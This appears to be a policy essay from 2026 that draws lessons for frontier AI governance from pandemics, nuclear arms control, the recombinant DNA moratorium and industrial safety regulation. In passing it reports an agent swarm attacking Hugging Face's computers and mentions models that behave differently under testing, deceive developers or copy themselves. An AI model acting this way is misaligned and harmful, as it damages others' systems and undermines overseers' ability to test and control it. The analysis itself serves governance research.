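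Some of Shumer's critics accept his evidence about AI. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, agree that AI can complete long and complex tasks at record speed, but they call his tone and his other conclusions irresponsible. John Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, disputes the comparison with AI, but recalls that people in technology saw the virus coming because they knew exponential curves from their own industry. People who are used to such curves may also see them where growth is about to stop.

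In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pedro Pavón objects more specifically that Covid-19 was fast, biological and "indifferent to human institutions", while AI reaches people through markets, regulation, purchasing decisions and liability rules. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform offices within weeks, because firms have to buy the software and reorganise around it. It is less reassuring about an AI agent that breaks into computers, because its targets don't have to buy it. Pavón also exaggerates the contrast, since institutions were part of the reason that Covid-19 killed very different numbers of people in Taiwan and Britain.

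In September 2026, just before a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping of China, the columnist Thomas Friedman argued that Covid-19 and the attacks of September 2001 both involved a failure of imagination. Experts had prepared for such events in theory, he wrote, but few people really imagined them. He does imagine an AI disaster, and he would rather be remembered for a false alarm than suffer the disaster.

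American officials in 1976 had no trouble imagining a deadly pandemic. Mathews gave Ford a book about the 1918 pandemic, and two of the most senior health officials exchanged terrible stories about it that they had heard from their fathers. Neustadt and Fineberg think that fear of the worst case kept Sencer from planning for the likely one, in which there would be side effects and lawsuits but no epidemic. In 2020 Taiwan and South Korea had recent experience of outbreaks and procedures based on it, which were more useful than imagination. Friedman's fable also weakens his own argument. The villagers ignore the boy when the wolf finally comes because he has raised false alarms before, so one harm of false alarms is that people stop believing later warnings.

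As a warning, however, Friedman's argument does not need to show that a disaster is likely. It gives good support to his first request, that the United States and China help protect water systems, power grids and the internet. That would be worth doing even if AI turned out to be harmless, because human attackers threaten the same systems. He also wants to slow AI development until people are sure they can control it. To justify that, he would need to estimate how likely the disaster is and say what evidence would make him sure. The condition he names for standing down is an agreement between the two governments. Like Ford's advisers, he does not say what finding about the danger would change his mind.

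Michael Lind draws the opposite lesson in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026), arguing that rushed regulation is bad regulation and that existing laws, modified where necessary, are adequate for AI. He sees AI as a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence, not as a single thing to regulate. The comparison in his title supports this policy only if fear led governments to make worse rules during Covid-19 than they would have made calmly, and if it threatens to do the same to AI law.

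The lost schooling is evidence for the first of these claims. But Britain rushed its rules in March 2020 largely because ministers had done so little in February. If haste is the problem, a government should write its emergency rules before the emergency, which supports legislating on AI sooner. Lind could reply that ministers already had the law they needed, and they did impose the first English lockdown under a 1984 public health act. But that act gave them broad powers to prevent the spread of disease, whereas Lind relies on criminal and civil law, which mostly punish harm after it has happened. His approach, like AEI's proposal, therefore does little about harms that nobody could compensate.

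### The seven features

| Feature | Swine flu, 1976 | Covid-19, early 2020 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth against reaction time | Officials feared national spread within weeks; first shots came after six months | A week's delay roughly doubled first-wave deaths | Some hacking abilities double within months; laws can take years |
| Delay between cause and visible harm | A few days | About three weeks from infection to death | Possibly months, while companies use models internally |
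| Reversibility | Vaccine could be stored, but not removed once injected | Restrictions could end; lost schooling remained | Developers cannot recall published model files |
| Number of actors | Everyone could spread it | Everyone could spread it | A few companies hold the strongest models |
| Instruments | A test for the virus, none for its severity | A test for the virus, and counts of deaths | Many tests, no agreed sign of danger |
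| Adaptation | Flu viruses mutate | New variants appeared later | Some models behave differently in tests; criminals change tactics |
| Cost | $135 million, side effects, lost trust | Wages, schooling, ordinary life | Depends on the measure; falls first on developers and their customers |

Growth is the similarity between AI risks and pandemics that people cite most often, but assumptions about growth misled officials in 1976. They based their estimate of how fast swine flu would spread on earlier pandemics, when the virus was hardly spreading. In 2020, epidemiologists could measure the growth of the harm directly. AI-assisted hacking is becoming more like Covid-19 in this respect, because investigators can count attacks, however imperfectly. Severe loss of control is still more like swine flu in March 1976, with some worrying early signs and a frightening worst case but no series of growing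 harms to measure.

The analogy with pandemics also holds for reporting delays. If infections double every three days and deaths follow three weeks after infection, the number of new infections per day is 128 times as high when the first victims die as it was when they caught the virus. A government that waits for deaths is therefore acting on information that is three weeks old. Governments also learn about frontier AI late if developers use new models internally for months before release. A reporting rule could remove much of that delay, but health officials have to test for a virus because no law can make it show its effects sooner.

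Health officials in 2020 also had a test for the virus and knew broadly how it spread. They disagreed about masks and schools, but they could be confident that people who stayed apart would infect fewer others. In AI policy, such confidence is justified for only some dangers. Shutting down the computers on which a program is copying itself will slow its spread, much as keeping people apart slows a virus. But nobody knows which measure would prevent a future model from deceiving its developers, so acting a week earlier might gain nothing.

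Almost all the damage done by Covid-19 restrictions arose because anyone could carry the virus, so governments had to change the behaviour of whole populations, including children who were in little danger themselves. Frontier AI currently comes from a few identifiable companies, which officials can inspect without closing schools. The damage done by lockdowns is therefore a poor argument against acting early with measures aimed at developers. It would be a better argument if the most capable models spread to ordinary users, or if a government wanted to switch off services that hospitals and businesses depend on.

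Waiting for visible harm before launching an emergency response suits influenza much better than AI. Neustadt and Fineberg accept in *Reflections* that no laboratory can predict how deadly a new strain will be, and that "some people have to die" somewhere in the world before an all-out campaign. This is grim but workable, because the first deaths would be a small fraction of a pandemic's total. Waiting would also work for AI dangers that begin with many small incidents, but not if the first serious loss of control could itself be catastrophic.

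### Preparedness as a model for AI

Governments cannot know which virus will cause the next pandemic, so they prepare for pandemics in general. They store equipment, hold exercises, agree in advance who will make decisions, and pay laboratories to look for unusual infections. Vaccine makers can also develop methods that are quick to adapt to a new virus. The British government borrowed from this approach in 2023, when it based its new AI taskforce on the one that had bought Covid-19 vaccines.

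Several parts of the pandemic model apply well to AI. Reports of unexplained AI incidents could give early warning, as reports of unexplained pneumonia do. Officials could arrange in advance which companies and data centres to call at night, and hospitals could practise working without a compromised system. These measures cost little and are useful whether the next emergency comes from an AI agent, a criminal or an ordinary software fault.

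A stockpile is harder to copy for AI, because a government has to know what to put in it. *Reflections* distinguishes stable targets, such as polio and measles, from a "slippery disease" like influenza. Doctors understood polio and measles, and the vaccines protected people for years. Influenza keeps changing, and its vaccine works for a season at best and may not match the strain. Neustadt and Fineberg would allow a national campaign against a slippery disease only under tight conditions, including a risk of death and a remedy known to work for the people most at risk. Known software flaws resemble the stable targets, and a government can pay for repairs now. There is not yet a remedy for loss of control to stockpile, so research on safeguards has to come first.

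The record of 2020 also shows that preparation on paper can do little to speed up a response. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, which ranked countries' readiness for epidemics, placed the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Both had laboratories, plans and famous experts, yet both wasted most of February 2020. South Korea, which ranked ninth, had a rule for approving tests in an emergency, and its officials used it within two weeks of the first case. A comparable test for AI would be an exercise that times how long a government takes to put an effective measure in place after a developer's warning.

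## Atomic weapons and genetic engineering: control sought before a disaster

Physicists in 1939 and biologists in 1974 feared dangers that would come out of their own laboratories, so unlike health officials facing a virus, they could decide not to do the experiments. AI developers are in a similar position, and in 2026 more than a thousand of their employees asked for ways to slow their industry down. The physicists failed to prevent an arms race, while the biologists stopped some of their work for seven months and then resumed it under rules they had largely written themselves.

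### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that if a neutron could make an atom release two more neutrons, the process might repeat and grow into an explosion. He patented the idea and gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After German chemists found at the end of 1938 that uranium atoms can split, Szilard began asking physicists in several countries not to publish measurements that would help someone build a bomb.

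Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused to withhold its results. In April 1939 it published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom releases, which determines whether a chain reaction can grow. The same month, German physicists wrote to their government about possible weapons. American physicists agreed in 1940 to let a committee hold back sensitive papers. The withheld results included the finding that very pure graphite is suitable for a reactor. German researchers tested less pure graphite, rejected it and relied on scarce heavy water, although historians disagree about how much that delayed them. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed why, and urged Stalin to start a bomb project.

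Sophia Hatz discusses two studies of this period in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Grace (2015) judges that Szilard's campaign had limited or ambiguous success at best, though it probably made physicists more aware of where their research was leading. Ord (2022) draws a lesson for AI from the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, which Soviet spies infiltrated despite its security. Ord rejects plans to leave AI safety work until just before somebody builds a very powerful system, because secrets would leak and rivals would be close behind, leaving little time for the work.

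### The Baruch Plan

Governments discussed international control of atomic weapons only after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. The plans of 1946 therefore came after a disaster but before the arms race they were meant to prevent.

In March 1946 a group of American officials and advisers under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had done much to shape. They thought that inspectors alone could never police national programmes, because a plant that makes fuel for reactors can also make material for bombs. They therefore proposed an international authority that would own the uranium and run every dangerous plant. Any nationally owned enrichment plant would then be illegal, so inspectors would only have to find it, without judging its purpose. The authority would spread its plants over several countries, and a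 government that seized one would alert all the others before it could build a bomb.

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch's version of 14 June 1946 added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

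Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), whose study Hatz summarises, attribute the Baruch Plan's failure to growing Cold War hostility, concern for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) put more weight on the Soviet belief that the plan would make American dominance permanent. A fairer draft might have succeeded if Baruch's terms were the problem, but not if Stalin was determined to have a bomb. The second explanation is more likely because Stalin had ordered an all-out programme in August 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe caution against concluding much from a single case. They also regard the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which governments seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive.

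### A smaller bargain, and what inspectors measure

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, required much less of the great powers. Five states that already had nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate on disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build any in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. They also agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the superpowers could agree on this because each was by then vulnerable to the other's weapons and neither wanted more countries to have them.

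The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty presumably helped keep the number down, along with American security guarantees and the expense of a bomb programme.

Much of the inspectors' work is accounting. For each plant they calculate

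missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If inspectors find only 82 kg, 8 kg is missing, the amount the IAEA treats as possibly enough for one bomb. The figure for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium is 25 kg. Inspectors weigh containers, identify the material by the radiation it gives off, and use seals and cameras to check whether anyone has moved it between visits. They also wipe surfaces for particles, which can reveal undeclared work.

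Controlling nuclear material works because a nuclear explosive requires plutonium or enriched uranium, and producing either in quantity takes a large industrial plant. The amount needed depends on physics and hardly changes from year to year. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium also leaves the plant 8 kg short, unlike copying a computer file, which leaves the original in place.

Even so, the accounting can miss enough material for a bomb. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% amounts to 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors also need the cameras and seals. Accounting also cannot cover a plant that inspectors don't know about. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered a large secret programme in Iraq, which was a member of the treaty and had been letting them visit its declared sites. In North Korea, by contrast, samples exposed a false declaration in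 1992, but other governments could not agree on an effective response, and the country tested a bomb in 2006.

### Forty-three attempts to learn from the bomb

Hatz reviewed the lessons scholars had drawn for AI from nuclear weapons. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and policy reports, then checked the references of the selected works. She kept works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She excluded those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending an existing treaty to military uses of AI. This left 43 works, which she sorted by the problem they address.

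One group of works studies the early years of atomic weapons, including Szilard and the Baruch Plan. Another is about strategy between rival states. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), for example, propose that governments could deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, much as nuclear powers deter attack by threatening retaliation. Works on international institutions most often discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency, usually with reservations. The newest group draws on the domestic regulation of nuclear power and is the most optimistic. One proposal in this group would require developers to show that risks stay below a limit set in advance.

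Hatz's main conclusion is that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ. It provides concepts for describing rivalry, shows which approaches have failed, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. People can also learn from the differences, for example by working out why the IAEA's methods would fail for AI.

This is most convincing for warnings, but Hatz selected works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history, so her sample cannot show how often people looked for lessons and found nothing useful. Borrowed concepts also bring assumptions. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to tell if the other has attacked, and it is much less clear that one government could tell how close another was to superintelligence.

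Critics think AI differs too much from nuclear weapons for the analogy to hold. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, object that AI is a general-purpose technology, so a system that helps chemists design medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Private companies also do most AI development. In 2023, companies worldwide built 51 notable AI models and governments built two. Intelligence agencies can notice reactors and centrifuges crossing a border, but anyone can copy a published model unnoticed.

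The objection about detection is the most serious. Klyman and Piliero exaggerate the contrast on general-purpose use by describing a sharp line between civilian and military nuclear technology. Enriching uranium for power stations takes most of the work needed to enrich it for bombs, and in 1974 India tested a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The count of 51 models is also a poor guide to the frontier, where a few companies lead. Private ownership may even help, since a government can order a company in its own country to open its records, which no government could have ordered Stalin to do.

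### Are AI chips like fissile material?

Even Klyman and Piliero accept that AI resembles nuclear weapons in one way. Training a frontier model requires large numbers of specialised chips, just as making a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium. Production of the most advanced chips is concentrated in one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes most of them. Ownership is concentrated too. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75% and the Chinese share at 15%.

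By Bartha's test, the analogy needs the same causal connection in both cases. A state without fissile material cannot have a nuclear weapon. The connection holds fairly well for training AI, because a developer without enough chips cannot build a new frontier model. It is much weaker once the model exists, because people can copy the model without training it again and need only enough chips to run it, whereas each further bomb needs more plutonium.

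The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling also keeps falling. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 64,000 chips today would need 1,000 in four years. An inspector who looks for 8 kg of plutonium can use the same figure for decades, while an AI inspector would have to keep lowering the threshold and would soon have far more buildings to visit.

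Sastry and colleagues point out, in a work that Hatz reviews, that chips emit no telltale radiation. Power supply and cooling equipment make a very large data centre hard to hide, but its appearance does not reveal what the chips are doing. Baker (2023) is more hopeful, arguing that experts could make the problem no harder than those nuclear inspectors have handled before, if they focus on chips and develop the methods in time.

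The comparison therefore supports a register of large chip stocks and inspections of the biggest data centres. These would show who could train a frontier model and perhaps give some warning, but they would do nothing about models already in circulation.

### The biologists' moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that could cause tumours in hamsters into a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist telephoned to ask what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much simpler way to join DNA from different organisms and multiply it in bacteria, and other laboratories soon asked for the materials.

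In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The signatories admitted that their concern rested on judgement about potential risks rather than demonstrated ones. They wanted the halt to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to keep the organisms from spreading. They also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider guidelines.

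About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, but that a few experiments were still too dangerous. The precautions were physical containment, which keeps organisms in the room, and biological containment, which uses bacteria too weak to survive outside it, so that a spill or a technician's carelessness is less dangerous. The British-based biologist Sydney Brenner championed biological containment at the meeting.

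NIH turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines had four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory bench, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks and filtered air. They also had levels of biological containment for the commonly used bacterium *E. coli*. At the middle level, EK2, no more than one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive and keep the foreign DNA under natural conditions. Experiments with riskier DNA required a more secure laboratory, a weaker bacterium or both.

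Evidence then accumulated that the danger was smaller than the signatories had feared. Specialists at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found them far less infectious than the virus. NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and again over the next few years, until most experiments needed no special permission.

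### Why it held, and what it left out

Nobody is known to have broken the 1974 moratorium. Few laboratories had the skills and materials, and their heads mostly knew one another, so anyone who broke it would have struggled to publish the results. Most of these laboratories also depended on public grants, which NIH and its foreign counterparts could withdraw. The moratorium covered two kinds of experiment, and everyone expected a meeting within months to reconsider it, so a biologist who complied lost very little and could do other work in the meantime.

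These conditions did not last. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The NIH guidelines bound only scientists who received federal money, although many companies followed them voluntarily. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA before NIH had certified it. They later destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved materials. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that such an agreement had been easier to reach in the 1970s because most of the scientists then worked for public institutions and could speak freely.

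The Asilomar organisers concentrated on laboratory accidents and set aside weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. Soviet scientists attended while their own government was building a secret programme that used genetic engineering to make weapons. The containment levels could not prevent this because they were designed for experimenters who wanted to prevent an escape. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents examined it.

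James Watson, one of the signatories, later said the moratorium had been a mistake. He may be right that the risk was negligible, but scientists know this partly from experiments they did after 1974. Having time to organise those experiments was worth a seven-month delay. The stricter guidelines that followed did more damage, because they held up harmless research for years.

### The seven features

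| Feature | Atomic weapons, 1945–46 | Genetic engineering, 1974–76 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth against reaction time | Second country had a bomb within four years; main treaty took 25 | Method spread within a year or two; halt took effect almost at once | New models within months; no agreed way to slow them |
| Delay between cause and visible harm | None for an explosion, years for an arms race | Unknown; weeks for an infection, perhaps decades for cancer | Possibly months while companies use models internally |
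| Reversibility | Bombs could be dismantled, knowledge remained | An escaped organism might spread for good; work could resume | Published models stay public; paused training can resume |
| Number of actors | One state with bombs and one determined to follow | A small community of laboratories | A few leading companies, mostly in two countries |
| Instruments | Scales and radiation detectors | None for the risk at first; animal tests later | Chip counts and model tests, but no measure of self-improvement |
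| Adaptation | States could hide plants | Bacteria could evolve; most scientists cooperated | Some models behave differently in tests; companies can relabel research |
| Cost | Sovereignty, and the American monopoly | Some months of delayed research | Revenue, market position and delayed benefits |

The small number of governments involved in 1946 did not help, because each would have had to give up what it thought protected it from the other. The biologists' halt covered a larger group and still held, since nobody's safety or income depended on breaking it. The small number of frontier developers is therefore less reassuring than it looks. In 2026 they are closer to the biologists in number, but what they would have to give up is closer to what the governments faced.

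The biologists were also better placed than AI developers to learn about the risk. They had no way to measure it in 1974, but they could develop one, because they could expose a mouse to an engineered bacterium and see whether it fell ill. AI developers can test how a current model behaves in a sealed environment, but they cannot test a system that nobody has built yet.

### The calls of 2026

More than 1,100 employees of leading technology firms published a joint statement on 28 July 2026, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include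 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement does not ask anyone to stop. It resembles the 1974 letter's call for a meeting and guidelines, without its call for a halt. The reason it gives is that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, a signatory and the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

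In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) went further and called for slower improvement of AI capabilities. He argued for this because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worried that such a swarm might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

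Amodei also explained why he saw little sense in a pause in 2023, when an open letter asked for one of six months. The models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, so he could not see what researchers would do with the time. Berg's group, in 1974, planned to use its pause to assess the hazards and devise containment. Amodei now argues that today's models can teach researchers a lot about what can go wrong, and that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. That is plausible, but as Gan noted, nobody has measured how productive such research is.

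His follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable and proposes legislation instead. One of its five principles is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had meanwhile postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities during the first 14 days after training. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

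Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day waiting period hopelessly short. He supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous capabilities. Six waiting periods of 14 days would add only 84 days, while periods of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540. These figures overstate the delay, because older models could continue the research during each wait.

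According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. But a control rod absorbs neutrons, so fewer atoms split in the next round, whereas a waiting period leaves the new model just as capable. The waiting period is more like a reactor's delayed neutrons, a small share that appear seconds late and slow the chain reaction enough for operators to move the rods. That delay is useful because operators have instruments to read and a way to control the reaction. A waiting period for AI likewise needs a finding that would extend it and someone with the authority to act on that finding.

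Frontier AI clearly shares only one of the conditions that made the biologists' halt work, a small number of developers. Investors provide most of the money, so no public funder can threaten to withdraw it. Anthropic's 14 days are short and defined, but they bind only Anthropic. Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In 1974 the request went to all laboratories at once, and nobody expected to overtake a competitor by ignoring it.

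An older proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), is closer to the biologists' approach. It suggests that a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities should pause certain work, and that other developers should pause too once notified. The pause therefore has a trigger and a limited scope. The Statement on Superintelligence, reprinted in Future of Life Institute's *Long view leadership on existential threats*, is much further from the biologists' approach. It calls for a prohibition that would last until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, and so might never end.

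One government could in principle solve competition between companies, through a law or an exemption from competition rules. Competition with China raises the same difficulty as in 1946. Amodei wants an agreement with China but also supports restricting its access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called his essay an attempt to preserve American dominance, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Soviet objection to Baruch was very similar. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that whoever wins AI wins, although his government agreed with China in September on a channel for AI incidents.

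Commentators disagree about what would bring China into an AI agreement. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. The American bomb monopoly was a much stronger threat in 1946 and did not produce an agreement. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, would start from what both sides stand to lose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is some evidence for this approach, since it followed a shared fear, but it is also a discouraging precedent, because the superpowers came to share that fear only after they had built thousands of weapons.

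Any agreement would need verification. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express describes Amodei's ladder of four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on self-improvement, which Amodei models on SALT, the American-Soviet arms talks that led to limits on missiles in 1972. The column objects that satellites could count missile silos, but nobody can count self-improvement from outside. It offers the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as a better guide. That treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which were much harder to detect.

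Amodei's evaluators would work inside the companies, as IAEA inspectors work inside plants, so they could see more than satellite images show. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that companies have let evaluators in and already withheld some of the promised access to protect their intellectual property. Nuclear inspectors face similar restrictions, though they can do much of their work by measuring material, without learning how the plant operates. Someone checking whether a model is speeding up AI research has to look at the research itself, which is what the company most wants to hide.

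### An international agency or a Manhattan Project

The Korea Times calls for voluntary pledges to lead to binding rules and an international enforcement body. People who propose this often have the IAEA in mind, but that agency depends on things AI lacks so far: a material to count, a treaty that defines what inspectors look for, and great powers that want the inspectors to succeed. An AI agency could begin with tasks that need less agreement, such as collecting incident reports and developing ways to verify chip use, but it could not enforce a speed limit on AI until someone had found a way to measure the speed.

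Others want a Manhattan Project for AI safety, as the policy analyst Samuel Hammond proposed in 2023. The original cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, which is the scale of effort supporters have in mind. The comparison describes the work itself less well. The physicists knew they had succeeded when their test device exploded in July 1945, but safety researchers have no comparable test because a model that behaves well for a year may still fail later.

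The Manhattan Project is also an awkward precedent for precaution. The scientists who urged President Roosevelt to support research on an atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 Allied intelligence indicated that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, yet only one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project for reasons of conscience. A large state laboratory for AI safety would have to study the most capable models and would learn how to improve them. Its founders would need to decide in advance who may use that knowledge and under what conditions the laboratory would close.

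## Accidents, bank failures and other shocks that produced oversight

Most safety agencies were created after accidents persuaded people they were needed, although the biologists wrote their rules in 1974 before anyone had been hurt. Advocates of a similar agency for AI have to consider what happens if the accident comes first, and whether anyone will be able to learn from it.

### Steam boilers

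Steamboat boilers had been bursting on American rivers for about two decades before Congress regulated them. Engineers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had studied the causes with federal money and proposed rules in 1836. In April 1838, all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Congress passed its first steamboat law ten weeks later.

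Congress passed the law quickly but left it vague. Inspectors had to certify that boilers were safe, but the law did not define "safe" and let local judges choose the inspectors. In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* burned on the Hudson River after racing another boat, killing at least 70 people. Congress passed a much better law within 33 days, because it was already debating a bill and had 14 years of failures to learn from. Inspectors now had to fill each boiler with water once a year and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working level. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler leaked during the test instead of exploding later.

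Enforcement was still local and uneven. In 1865 the overloaded steamboat *Sultana*, which had a badly patched boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed well over 1,000 people. Congress created a national inspection service in 1871, 33 years after the first steamboat law.

These laws did not cover factory boilers on land. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent its own engineers to examine the boilers it insured. It had good reason to inspect carefully because it paid for explosions, but its methods could not reveal every fault. In 1905 a boiler with a hidden crack in a seam destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people, and the state then began to regulate how manufacturers built boilers.

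Trout, Dattani and Kvist, who all work for an AI insurance company, recommend a similar role for insurers in AI in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. They cite Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance association of 1752, the laboratory that insurers funded to test electrical products, and the institute that insurers founded in 1959 to study car safety. But an insurer has little reason to search for faults whose costs would fall mostly on others. Munich Re's policy for AI errors pays at most $50 million, while the largest developers may face liabilities of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

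### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed. Thinking the reactor had too much water, the operators cut back the emergency pumps, and about half the core melted. The containment building held in nearly all the radiation, and nobody has conclusively traced a death to the accident.

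The industry had missed a warning. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had made the same mistake. Their reactor was running at low power, so it escaped damage. An engineer at the manufacturer urged colleagues to send other plants new instructions, but they had not sent them by the time of the accident.

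Within two weeks, President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny. Its October report blamed poor training, confusing control rooms and a belief, shared by the industry and its regulator, that the plants were already safe enough. It also recommended that the industry set and police its own standards. In December 1979, nine months after the accident, the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experts from some plants to inspect others.

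INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but insurance also gives it leverage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that plant owners must belong to INPO to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer, which uses INPO's inspections to set premiums. Unplanned shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by 2000. The federal regulator tightened its own rules in the same period, so INPO deserves only part of the credit.

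In the 2026 Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power*, David Victor calls for AI companies to adopt peer review like that of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose advisory board he sits on. He separates learning about new risks, which INPO does well, from punishing firms that break rules. In Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj suggests that developers evaluate each other's models before release. He thinks they have a selfish reason to cooperate, because one company's accident could ruin the reputation of all. American support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident.

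The electricity companies also had the advantage of mostly serving separate regions, so an inspector from another company learned little that he could use to take their customers. A rival AI developer's inspector could learn a great deal that would help his company compete. New companies may also see less reason to join. Futurism's *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups* reports that only one of nine new nuclear companies has joined INPO, although every earlier operator did.

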